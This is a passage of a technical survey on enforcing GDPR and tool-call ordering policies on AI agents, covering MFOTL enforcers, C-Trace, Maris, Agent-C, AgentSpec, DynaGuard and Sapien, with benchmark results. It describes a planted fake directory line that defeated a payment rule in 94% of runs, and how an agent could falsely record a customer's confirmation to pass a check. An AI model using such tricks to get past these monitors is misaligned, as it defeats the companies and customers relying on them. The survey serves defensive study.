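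| No use after erasure | 1 | The log recorded a final payment after the application was marked complete |

The eight missing erasures point to a real gap in the foundation's procedures, while the late payment entry looks like a clerical slip. All 17 violations depend on how the researchers interpreted the log. If "complete" did not mean that the foundation had deleted the data, the last violation would not count as one. The log also lacked the entries needed to check compliance with other rights, such as a person's right to see their data.

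### Why rule 5 needs more than a refusal

A monitor can report that data was not erased, but it cannot erase the data itself. Rule 5 of the GDPR formulas also names the data item `d`, so `erase_request(c, d)` implies `eventually[0,30 days] erase(c, d)`. This matters because a customer may want only some data erased. Arfelt and colleagues mention an airline passenger who wants his ex-wife removed as an emergency contact, but not his father.

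To enforce such a rule, a program must be able to change what happens. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić sort events by the control that the enforcer has over them:

- An event is **observable** if the system reports it to the enforcer.
- An event is **suppressable** if the enforcer can stop it from happening.
- An event is **causable** if the enforcer can make it happen.

The control depends on how developers build the system. For the retailer, it might look like this:

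| Event | Enforcer's control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `use` | can suppress | the agent must ask before each use |
| `erase` | can cause | the database has a deletion function that the enforcer can call |
| `consent`, `withdraw`, `erase_request` | can only observe | the customer decides |

Cedar and Dogwood can only suppress events. Even if they refused every tool call after Ana's request, the trace would still lack the erasure.

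A policy is *enforceable* if some enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times. It is *transparently enforceable* if an enforcer can do this while stepping in only when the policy would otherwise be broken. Rule 4 is enforceable because an enforcer could block every use of customer data, though this would make the agent useless. It is also transparently enforceable, because the enforcer can block only the uses that lack consent.

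These definitions leave open which events an enforcer *should* control. WhyEnf, an enforcement tool from 2024, checks whether a formula is enforceable and suggests changes if it is not. If `use` is only observable, the tool suggests making it suppressable, or else making consent or legal grounds causable. Each of these changes would make the formula enforceable, but an enforcer that caused consent would be recording consent that Ana never gave.

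### EnfPoly, WhyEnf and EnfGuard

EnfPoly, which extends MonPoly, was the first of three enforcers from the same research group. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) presented it and proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an MFOTL formula is enforceable. EnfPoly therefore accepts only formulas in a restricted form, where every violation must involve either a suppressable event that is happening now or a causable event that is missing now.

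A violation of rule 4 involves a use, so EnfPoly suppresses the use. A violation of rule 5 can be written as "the customer requested erasure at least 30 days ago, and there has been no erasure since". The missing event is the erasure, so EnfPoly causes it. Any enforceable policy that doesn't depend on the future provably has an equivalent in this form, as long as no event is both suppressable and causable. A person may have to find that equivalent by hand.

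EnfPoly acts only when an event arrives, so it can miss a deadline that falls on a day without events. One solution is to erase the data as soon as the customer asks. *Enforcing the GDPR* offers this version alongside the 30-day one and suggests that it may be closer to the spirit of the law, which requires erasure "without undue delay".

WhyEnf can also act when the clock advances. Hublet and colleagues illustrate this with a request on day 10, followed by no other event until day 50:

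| Day | What WhyEnf does |
|---|---|
| 10 | records that it must ensure erasure within 30 days |
| 11 | updates the time left to 29 days |
| 39 | updates the time left to 1 day |
| 40 | orders the erasure, just before the clock moves on |
| 50 | has nothing left to do for this request |

An enforcer that waited for the next event would have acted on day 50, ten days late.

WhyEnf can enforce some liveness properties, which no monitor can check. An enforcer can satisfy "if the company collects data, it eventually deletes it" by choosing a deadline, such as one year, and deleting the data then. This isn't transparent, since the company might have deleted the data itself later. WhyEnf still can't enforce the requirement to collect only necessary data, because satisfying the formula would mean blocking all collection or forcing the company to use everything it collected.

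Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf by replaying the Dreyer log at high speed. They had no access to the foundation's system, so the test measured how fast WhyEnf reached decisions, not whether data was deleted. WhyEnf enforced six of the seven formulas they tried, all except the one on necessary data. At the highest replay speed where it kept up on all six, it handled 51 events per second with a maximum delay of 96 milliseconds.

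*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents EnfGuard, which adds sums, counts, named formulas and functions written in Python. EnfGuard supports all 39 policies in the paper's benchmarks, compared with 17 for WhyEnf and seven for EnfPoly. With sums, an enforcer can also handle a rule like the daily cap by suppressing the refund that would exceed it.

The table shows the highest average rates, in events per second, at which each tool kept up with the Dreyer log in the 2025 tests:

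| Policy | EnfPoly | WhyEnf | EnfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and withdrawal | 6,480 | 101 | 1,619 |
| Erasure within 30 days | not supported | 3,238 | 3,238 |
| Largest GDPR formula | not supported | 25 | 810 |

EnfPoly is the fastest on the consent policy, but it handles far fewer policies. The original log had only about 11 relevant events a day, so any of these speeds would have been enough for the foundation. Sums and similar calculations slow EnfGuard down, to between 20 and 640 events per second on six fraud-detection policies. EnfGuard was too slow for real-time use on one policy from another benchmark, which is based on the Internet Computer.

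### Enforcement inside web applications

The 2023 study went beyond replaying logs by building three working web applications: a microblog, a conference management system and a health record manager. The applications ran in an environment that tagged each piece of user input and passed the tag on to everything computed from it.

Before an application showed or sent anything, the environment looked up the tags on that output. It reported a `use` event for each tag, with the output's purpose, and waited for EnfPoly's decision. If Ana had not consented to that purpose, the environment blocked the output. If she asked for erasure, EnfPoly instructed the environment to delete everything in the database with her input's tag or reset it to a default value.

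Tags can put two people's rights in conflict. If the application combines Ana's data with Ben's, showing the result to Ana might reveal something Ben did not agree to share. The researchers gave consent priority over access, so Ana sees the result only if Ben's consent allows it.

Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, up to about ten times as long as in versions without privacy enforcement. The applications spent 70–90% of that time waiting for the enforcer. Code written specifically for privacy made up less than 10% of each application.

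Hublet and colleagues also compared their coverage with a public list of GDPR violations. In 66% of the cases, the list cited an article that their system at least partly addresses. They call this a rough upper limit, because a case may involve a part of an article that the system cannot enforce. Another 22% cited the article on security, which is outside the system's scope.

The environment can track data because developers write the applications in a language that carries the tags along with the data. A language model has no such mechanism, so the cautious approach for an agent would be to give everything the model writes the tags of everything it has read.

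### Checking DAPRECO's formulas

In 2024, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić returned to the more ambitious goal of translating the law closely, this time into formulas that an enforcer could use. They set four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | an enforcer can keep the system compliant, ideally transparently | a tool such as WhyEnf |
| Instrumentable | the system can report, suppress and cause the events as the policy assumes | technical experts |
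| Faithful | the formulas and the definitions of events match the law | mainly legal experts |
| Understandable | both professions can read the formulas after moderate training | both |

Researchers wrote software that converted 966 DAPRECO formulas into MFOTL. They examined the converted formulas for the provisions of Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17 that DAPRECO covers. They found predicates with unclear meanings, variables with no function and mistakes about time.

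Their detailed example is Article 7(1), which says that a company relying on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In simplified form, with *x* for an act of processing and *k* for an act of consent, the formula changed as follows:

```
DAPRECO:
  process(x, c) and give_consent(k, c)
    implies can_demonstrate(k)

corrected:
  process(x, c) and based_on(x, k)
    and once give_consent(k, c)
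    implies can_demonstrate(k)
```

The converted DAPRECO formula applies only if Ana consents at the moment the company processes her data. If she consented in January and the company used her data in March, the formula would not require the company to demonstrate anything. Adding "once" makes the formula cover earlier consent too. The researchers also changed how the formula links processing to consent. In DAPRECO's version, processing was based on a purpose and consent authorised that purpose, whereas in the law the processing itself is based on consent.

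DAPRECO's developers had used this article to show how legal experts could validate their formulas. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the problems because nobody had documented what the predicates meant, and because the notation for time was too complicated. Some of that notation had no exact definition, so Hublet and colleagues had to reconstruct one before converting it. A defender of DAPRECO could argue that the mistake about time came from this reconstruction.

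No lawyer took part in the case study, though one might have helped settle the question. The researchers cite a legal commentary for their uncontroversial view that consent can come before processing. By their own standard, they have not tested whether their other changes are faithful to the law.

The corrected formula passed WhyEnf's check for transparent enforceability. The enforcer blocks processing whenever the company cannot demonstrate consent. But "can demonstrate" is another open-ended term that enters the formula as a predicate. The system itself has to report whether the predicate holds, and a court may disagree about what counts as a demonstration.

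The researchers want to extend the work to more of the GDPR, with several legal and technical experts and a notation easier to read than MFOTL. They also leave open how to turn a general formula about "processing" into a precise policy for one system. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, addresses the related problem of connecting a policy's abstract events to a program's concrete actions. At the retailer, for example, someone has to decide which of the agent's tool calls count as using Ana's data for marketing.

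## GDPR predicates checked on an agent's tool calls

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a system that checks an agent's run against four GDPR principles. Developers write a table that assigns each tool a purpose, such as marketing. C-Trace labels each step of the run with purposes and kinds of data, then checks the labels against four predicates, one for each principle.

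### Labelling each event

C-Trace records six kinds of event: user messages, agent replies, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. Only the application can add a consent event, for example when a customer ticks a box. If a customer writes that they agreed yesterday, C-Trace records only a user message.

An event can carry two labels. One lists the categories of personal data in the event, such as an email address or a date of birth. A program called the extractor finds these by matching patterns in the text. The other label lists the purposes that the event serves. For a tool call, these are the tool's purpose in the developer's table, plus any other purpose that the user's request names. This is the table for Shopper, a retail agent that the researchers adapted from an OpenAI sample application:

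| Purpose | Data it needs | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| support | email, order number | `lookup_customer`, `refund_item`, `notify_customer` |
| sales | email, order number | `order_item` |
| marketing | email | `send_marketing_email` |

The policy also lists purposes that need no consent because the company relies on a "legitimate interest" instead. Support is one of them.

C-Trace checks each call before it executes. It then forwards the call, blocks it, or removes the unnecessary data and checks again. Later checks ignore blocked calls, but C-Trace keeps them in a separate log for auditors.

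### The four predicates

Here *i* and *j* are positions in the trace, and an underscore marks a field that the predicate ignores:

```
consent:
  for every event i, data category d in i, purpose p of i:
    processes(i, d) and p not in legitimate_interests
      implies there is j < i with event j = Consent(_, p, true)

purpose limitation:
  for every event i, purpose p of i:
    p is in declared_purposes

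data minimisation:
  for every tool call i:
    each data category in i is in necessary(p)
      for at least one purpose p of i

erasure:
  for every i < j and customer identifier s:
    event i = Erasure(_, s) implies not discloses(j, s)
```

| Predicate | GDPR article | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 6(1)(a) and 7 | consent events, data categories, purposes |
| Purpose limitation | 5(1)(b) | purposes |
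| Data minimisation | 5(1)(c) | data categories, purposes |
| Erasure | 17 | erasure events, customer identifiers |

The consent and erasure predicates depend on earlier events. The other two depend only on the current event and its labels, so Cedar could express them if the host program supplied the labels.

A call with two purposes needs both to be declared and needs consent for each one that is not exempt, but it may carry any data that either purpose needs. An extra purpose label can make the consent check stricter and the minimisation check looser. If a tool is missing from the table and the request names no purpose, the call has no purpose label, so it passes the consent and purpose checks automatically. The minimisation check still allows it no personal data, so C-Trace blocks the call if the extractor recognises any.

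In C-Trace, a person decides in advance which data each purpose needs, which avoids the problem Arfelt and colleagues had with data minimisation. That person could still misjudge what the law allows.

The erasure predicate is weaker than rule 5. It forbids the agent from disclosing a customer's identifier after an erasure request, but it doesn't require anyone to delete the data. In the study, the agents' own software deleted the data on request. If that deletion failed silently, none of the four predicates would detect it.

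### Rule 4 on a short trace

C-Trace's consent predicate is looser than rule 4. For a marketing email, it requires only that an earlier event is a consent to marketing. It doesn't check which customer consented, and the event model doesn't include withdrawals of consent.

A system for groups of cooperating agents makes a different mistake. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Maris*, write privacy rules in MFOTL and check them with MonPoly. One of their rules lets an agent read a supplier's data if that supplier "once" consented and has not "once" revoked. The table applies this pattern to marketing emails, alongside C-Trace's predicate and the correct formula, "not withdraw(*c*) since consent(*c*)":

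| Event | C-Trace | Maris pattern | Rule 4 with "since" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana consents | – | – | – |
| Email to Ana | allow | allow | allow |
| Email to Ben | allow | deny | deny |
| Ana withdraws | – | – | – |
| Email to Ana | allow | deny | deny |
| Ana consents again | – | – | – |
| Email to Ana | allow | deny | allow |

C-Trace wrongly allows the email to Ben and the second email to Ana. The Maris pattern blocks both, but once Ana withdraws consent, it blocks marketing to her forever, even if she changes her mind.

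C-Trace omits the customer, which matters less if each session serves only one person. The application would then have to load Ana's earlier consent into each new session, unless she had withdrawn it, so the host's code would again handle much of rule 4. A withdrawal during the session would still have no effect. Delegation makes withdrawal even harder to handle. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a second agent may continue a task as if consent were still in force.

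### What the policy author can change

Kahani and colleagues wrote all four predicates in two policy languages, Rego and MFOTL, and in Python. The Python version enforces them. The Rego version is for auditors, who can run it on a stored trace with Open Policy Agent, the standard Rego engine. Rego keeps no history, so the auditor supplies the whole trace as a single input. The MFOTL version lets MonPoly check the same rules independently. For erasure, MonPoly searches for violations of the form "mentions(*s*) and once erasure(*s*)", a formula that refers only to the present and the past.

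The researchers ran the versions on the same traces to check whether they agree. The Python and MonPoly versions reported the same violations on all 400 traces in one test, and the Python and Rego versions did so on all 720 in another. This is good evidence that the three versions implement the same policy, though it doesn't prove that they agree on every possible trace.

A policy author normally edits only the tables, which list the declared purposes, the data each purpose needs, the purpose of each tool and the exemptions from consent. Software could completely compare two policies that differ only in their tables. The outcome for a call depends on its tool, its data categories, the purposes the request names, the purposes that already have consent and whether the call mentions an erased customer. The tables don't affect the erasure check, and the other conditions have a finite number of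 combinations, so a program could try them all. For example, it would find that moving `notify_customer` from support to marketing only makes the policy stricter, because notifications would then need consent and could no longer include an order number. Kahani and colleagues did not build such a program.

Developers can also replace a predicate, for instance to add customers and withdrawals. Comparing the tables would then no longer be enough, and no general method can compare arbitrary policies in Rego or MFOTL. Maris policies always have this problem, because the people who write them supply their own formulas and choose whether a violation blocks a message, masks some of its fields or only triggers a warning.

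Maris is also slower than C-Trace. For rules about the past, it reruns MonPoly on the whole history before each action. In three test applications, its checks took 45 milliseconds to 2.1 seconds per task, and the whole system added 1% to 9% to the running time. C-Trace updates its predicates as events arrive, which took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event on a laptop.

### Tests on four agents

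Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on Shopper and three other agents: an airline agent, a medical-records agent and a bank agent that checks new customers' identities. All four used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers configured them to carry out every request. The violation rates without a monitor therefore don't show how often an ordinary agent would break the rules.

Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to cause violations, 100 for each predicate, and 100 legitimate dialogues. In half of the legitimate ones, the customer volunteered sensitive data or made a request that looked suspicious but was allowed.

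For comparison, the researchers ran two filters that check one event at a time. One blocks any call containing certain sensitive categories, such as health data. The other is Presidio, Microsoft's software for recognising personal data. A separate program, the oracle, read the events that each monitor had let through and decided whether they included a violation. Averaged over the four agents, violations got through in these shares of the hostile dialogues:

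| Type of violation | No monitor | Category filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without consent | 80% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Undeclared purpose | 60% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| Unnecessary data | 77% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 43% | 41% | 41% | 0% |

C-Trace raised no false alarms in the legitimate dialogues, and Presidio's false-alarm rate was at most 2%. The category filter stopped nearly all legitimate dialogues with the bank agent, which needs identity numbers.

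C-Trace's perfect score shows that the program works as intended, but not that its labels or its interpretation of the law are correct. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the score follows from the design when every label is correct. The oracle is separate code, but it uses the same trace and tables as the predicates and applies much the same tests. Its consent test, for example, looks for a marketing call with no earlier consent to marketing.

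The filters failed on consent and erasure because those rules depend on earlier events. Kahani and colleagues explain the failures on undeclared purposes the same way, but their purpose predicate examines only the current event. The filters failed there because they had no purpose label. The purpose predicate made little difference in these tests. With it switched off, undeclared-purpose violations got through in at most 19% of dialogues for any agent, because the consent predicate usually blocked the same call.

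To check the oracle, the researchers gave another copy of GPT-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles, without the predicates or the oracle's code, and asked it to judge each principle. This judge agreed with the oracle on 88% of the 251 sampled violations that the oracle had found: 100% for erasure, 99% for data minimisation, 91% for purpose limitation and 71% for consent. It also reported violations in 4% of legitimate dialogues. The sample could not reveal hostile dialogues in which the oracle had missed a violation.

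### Missing labels and false histories

The researchers also tested C-Trace with faulty category labels. When they removed 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the type of violation. This rose to up to 33% with a quarter of the labels removed and up to 60% with half removed. Adding false labels at a rate of 10% made C-Trace raise false alarms in up to 16% of legitimate dialogues.

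Kahani and colleagues call a 10% loss realistic, but a Presidio-based detector tested in *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) missed 25% of the personal data in one set of 100 texts and 48% in another. A retailer's email addresses and order numbers have regular formats, so they should be easier to find than names or medical details. For high-risk data, Kahani and colleagues suggest blocking a call when the extractor is unsure. Maris reduces the problem by making agents send structured messages with named fields, so a rule can refer directly to a field such as `phone`.

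Even a correct category label can be too coarse. A weather service may need a customer's city but not the name of the hospital they are visiting, though both are locations. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) rewrites such arguments before the call goes out, for example by replacing a hospital's address with "New York, NY". When three older models were tested on 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained unnecessary private data, and 36% to 76% still did when the prompt asked the model to minimise it. In a test on 307 calls, rewriting reduced a score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, and every call remained valid. The median delay was under 2 milliseconds. The system depends on recognising private data, and its basic detector found only about 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

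The history can also be incomplete or false. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly to check recorded agent runs against rules that required an earlier approval or consent for risky actions. The recordings from AgentDojo, a collection of agent security tests, contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. This flagged 70% of successful attacks but also 29% of harmless runs. None of the three collections they studied had real timestamps, so they had to write their own logs to try out rules with time windows.

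Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that allowed payments only to accounts already in the trace. A single planted line that looked like a directory entry defeated the rule in 94% of the banking runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The attack failed when the rule counted only accounts returned by the agent's own lookups. C-Trace similarly accepts consents only from the application.

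### Whether the stated purpose is the real one

Purpose labels are harder to verify. Suppose the agent uses `notify_customer` to tell Ana her refund has arrived and includes an advertisement for a new product. The table labels this tool "support", so the call needs no consent. Support is a declared purpose, and the message uses only Ana's email address and order number. The call satisfies all four predicates, although part of its purpose is marketing.

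As a partial safeguard, C-Trace adds any purpose named in the user's request to the call's labels. If someone asks the agent to send a promotion through `notify_customer`, the call should also get the label "marketing" and therefore need consent. This doesn't help when the agent adds an advertisement unprompted. Kahani and colleagues say that a policy must state explicitly which purpose and legal basis apply to each tool call. Their noise affected only data categories, so they never tested wrong purpose labels. They attribute the judge's low agreement on consent to ambiguity over when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. This may reflect the same labeling problem. A retailer could reduce the risk by limiting `notify_customer` to fixed templates, so that the agent can't add an advertisement.

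Determining the purpose of an action was a problem before AI agents. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticises policies that treat purposes as names without a meaning. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines purpose through planning, so whether an action is for treatment, for example, depends on its place in a sequence of actions. On this view, a label on a single tool call can't establish the call's purpose, because looking up Ana's order could be a step towards either a refund or an advertisement.

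Some newer systems for agents collect more evidence about purpose:

- *EPISTEME* (2026) makes a coding agent declare the type of each command and the reason for it, then compares the declaration with the changes to the agent's files. This would not separate a delivery update from an advertisement, since both have the effect of sending an email.
- *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request and blocks tools that the request does not justify. It could stop `send_marketing_email` when Ana has asked only about a refund. The certificate does not prove that every later use of the data a tool returns serves the same purpose.
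- AudAgent translates a company's published privacy policy into automata that check the agent's use of data, but it reduces purposes to "relevant" and "irrelevant". Data counts as relevant if it appears again later in the task, so using Ana's address for an unwanted advertisement would make it relevant.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system whose permissions leave out purposes. GAAP asks users which outside parties may receive each item of their data, stores the answers, tracks the data through the agent's program and blocks any disclosure the user has not allowed. It also records what each service has received, because a later reply from that service may contain the same data. In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack and lowered the agents' success rate by at most 10%. It relies on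 correct descriptions of who can see the data sent to each tool, and on users keeping private data out of their prompts. It also cannot express rule 4, because its permissions don't specify purposes. If Ana lets the retailer's email provider have her address for delivery updates, the same permission covers sending it there for marketing.

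## Agent-C and Sapien: two other ways to constrain the order of calls

C-Trace's users mostly edit tables, but a company with its own rules about the order of tool calls needs a language to write them in. MFOTL is hard to write correctly, and two research systems offer simpler notations. Most rules in Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, relate one tool call to another. A policy in Sapien, released in October 2026, describes the whole sequences of calls an agent may make for a single task.

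### Agent-C's rules about pairs of calls

An Agent-C specification joins a few basic forms with "and", "or" and "not". Here *P* and *Q* are tools, and *p* and *q* are conditions:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `forall(P, p)` | every call to *P* meets *p* |
| `exists(P, p)` | at least one call to *P* meets *p* |
| `before(P, p, Q, q)` | every call to *P* that meets *p* comes after a call to *Q* that meets *q* |
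| `after(P, p, Q, q)` | every call to *P* that meets *p* comes before a call to *Q* that meets *q* |
| `seq(P, p, Q, q)` | at some point, a call to *P* that meets *p* comes before a call to *Q* that meets *q* |

Conditions can compare the arguments of the two calls. In a `before` rule, they can also use the earlier call's output and read stored data through a state check, which is a small read-only function supplied by the tool's developers. For example, one policy in the tests allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The agent may never have looked up the original method, so the rule uses `payment_method_same` to check the refund's payment method against the order database.

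Agent-C numbers the calls in a trace but doesn't record their times. Rule 2 therefore needs a state check for its 15-minute limit:

```
before(
  issue_refund(customer=c1, amount=.*), True,
  f:identity_check(customer=c2),
  c1 == c2 && output(f) == "passed" &&
  state(minutes_since_check(c1)) <= 15
)
```

`True` makes the rule cover every refund, and `.*` accepts any amount. The condition `c1 == c2` rules out Ben's refund. As with Cedar, the retailer has to write `minutes_since_check` itself.

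Rule 1 is `forall(issue_refund(amount=a), a <= 500)`. Agent-C has no operator for sums, so rule 3, the daily cap, needs another state check. Rule 4, on consent, also needs one because it involves three events: a consent, a use of data, and a withdrawal that must not occur between them. Combining a `before` rule for consent with a negated `seq` for withdrawal would wrongly ignore renewed consent, as the Maris rule does.

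Combining forms with "or" can also go wrong. The published specification for customer details lets an agent identify a customer by email or by name and postcode, and joins two `before` rules with "or". Read literally, it requires that *all* lookups follow an email check or that *all* lookups follow a name check. If an agent identified Ana by email and Ben by name in the same session, it would break both rules, although it had identified both customers. The tests couldn't reveal this problem if each session involved only one customer. A single identification tool that takes the method as an argument would avoid it.

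### Asking a solver before each call

Agent-C translates the specification into first-order logic, which has quantifiers and predicates but no temporal operators. Order becomes a comparison between step numbers. Rule 2 turns into:

```
for every step t:
  if step t is issue_refund(customer=c)
  then there is a step u < t such that
    step u is identity_check(customer=c)
    and its output was "passed"
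    and minutes_since_check(c) at step t <= 15
```

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to determine whether the trace and the specification can both be true. The steps so far are fixed, but the solver can choose any later steps. If step 1 is Ana's check and step 2 is Ben's refund, no later step can put a check of Ben before step 2, so the solver finds a contradiction and Agent-C rejects the refund.

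If an `after` rule requires every opened file to be closed later, Agent-C still lets the agent open one, because the solver can always find a possible later call that closes it. Agent-C checks the rule again when the model tries to finish, with the trace marked as complete. If the file is still open, the session ends in an error. An `after` rule could detect a missing erasure at the end of a session, but it would not perform the erasure or track a 30-day deadline.

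How early Agent-C can intervene depends on the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C controls the text as it is generated. It checks the type of each argument and can delete one faulty argument without discarding the rest. Once the arguments are complete, it runs the state checks and queries the solver before the call reaches the tool. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the tool name and makes the model generate something else. Commercial providers don't give outsiders this control, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole of a call that breaks a rule and sends the prompt again. If it runs out of attempts, it adds an error message to the prompt.

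Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the trace compliant, provided no other program changes the tools' data at the same time. Agent-C's formulas contain quantifiers, which Cedar's designers avoided because a solver may fail to reach an answer for them. Agent-C gives the Z3 solver two minutes per query and releases a call only if Z3 finds a solution, so a timeout blocks the call.

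A later system, *MENTOR* (2026), also checks arguments with an SMT solver. It combines this with strategies computed from temporal rules, so it can advise the agent on what to do next as well as block calls.

### Tests on retail and airline tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and added to each group 17 hostile tasks, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. A run "conforms" if it never breaks the policy. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and the run conforms.

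Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The paper also reports that task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%. These success figures don't match its detailed results for the ordinary tasks:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
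| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The average of these rates, weighted by number of tasks, rises from about 66% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61% to 64% for GPT-5. The gain is similar to the reported one, but the averages are lower than those reported.

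The hostile tasks account for much of the difference in conformance. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of the 17 hostile retail tasks and did what the attacker wanted in five. With Agent-C, neither model caused any of the intended harm. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such policies more reliably without Agent-C.

Like C-Trace's perfect score, the 100% figures follow from the design, because the researchers measured conformance against the same specification that Agent-C enforces. A run can therefore conform to the specification and still break the company's policy. For instance, some rules require the customer's confirmation before the agent changes an order. The agent records this confirmation by calling `action_confirmed`, a tool the researchers added. A model could call it when the customer never confirmed, and the call would still satisfy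 the rule.

### AgentSpec and DynaGuard

For open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two existing guardrails. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language whose rules have a trigger, a check and a response. Rule 2 would look like this:

```
rule @check_identity
trigger issue_refund
check !recently_verified
enforce stop
end
```

The developer writes `recently_verified` as a Python function that can inspect the agent's history. AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so this function must contain the entire condition on the past. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

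The other guardrail, DynaGuard, is a language model that reads a conversation and judges whether it breaks rules written in English. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 543 conversations, some of which required counting or several steps of reasoning to judge. The largest version had an F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The F1 score reflects both missed violations and false alarms.

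The table shows the results on ordinary tasks for Qwen3-32B, the largest open-weight model in the Agent-C tests:

| Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

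Agent-C more than doubled the success rate on both sets of tasks, partly because a run that breaks the policy can't count as a success. AgentSpec did slightly better on airline tasks. DynaGuard made the retail agent less useful than it was with no guardrail. In one retail conversation, DynaGuard let the agent reveal an order to a customer the agent had not identified, yet rejected many other calls.

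AgentSpec's lower conformance partly reflects the rules the researchers wrote for it. In one case, the agent identified a customer and then opened another customer's order. AgentSpec checks are ordinary Python code, so a developer could probably have written one that looked up the order's owner.

Agent-C makes the agent slower. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, success was 42.1% when Agent-C controlled the text during generation and 36.5% when it had to send the prompt again. Control during generation also reduced the number of tokens generated per turn by 40%.

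### Sapien's permitted sequences

An Agent-C specification stays the same from one conversation to the next, which suits an agent with one job. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose assistants. Such an assistant should call `send_money` if a user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but the same call is probably theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule would have to allow both calls or block both.

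Sapien therefore creates a new policy for every request. Before the agent starts, a language model called the policy generator writes the policy from the request and the tools' documentation. The generator doesn't see emails or web pages, so an attacker can't influence the policy by planting instructions in them.

For a single request, only a few courses of action make sense, so describing them is easier than listing every possible misuse. A Sapien policy is a pattern for whole sequences of calls, in a notation that extends regular expressions, which programmers use to search text:

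```
a . b     a, then b
a + b     either a or b
a*        a any number of times, or not at all
a+        a at least once
a || b    both, with their steps mixed in any order
```

Sapien allows a call if the calls so far, with this one added, form the beginning of some permitted sequence. The last operator, shuffle, is for requests with independent parts. Under `(identity_check . issue_refund) || (read_sales . send_report)`, the agent can read the sales figures before, between or after the two refund steps, but it can't issue the refund before the check. Without shuffle, the policy would have to list every allowed order of the four calls.

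Suppose a support worker asks the agent to refund Ana $80. With rule 2 included, the policy could be:

```
(identity_check(customer="Ana")@checks)+ .
issue_refund(customer="Ana", amount=PREDICATE(allowed))

def allowed(amount):
    return amount == 80 and any(
        c.result["passed"] and
        time.time() - c.result["time"] <= 900
        for c in checks)
```

The part `@checks` saves each identity check and its result in a list. When the agent proposes the refund, Sapien runs the Python function `allowed`, which looks for a passed check less than 900 seconds old. The notation has no time windows, so the example works only if the identity tool reports the time of each check.

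The plus sign after the first line lets the agent repeat the check. Without it, a failed or expired check would end the task, because the policy wouldn't permit a second one. This policy also forbids everything it doesn't mention, including looking up Ana's order. To enforce rule 2 as a standing rule, the retailer would have to write a pattern covering everything else the agent may do.

Sapien compiles each pattern into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress. A call can fit the pattern in more than one way. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob, and both tasks begin with an email search. The first search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent later forwards a message, Sapien discards any possibility in which the search for the forwarding task did not return Acme's invoice.

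### Deferred holes and questions for a model

Some requests don't reveal which actions they need. If a user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy generator can't know what the list contains. It can permit one call, to fetch the list, and leave a hole after it:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

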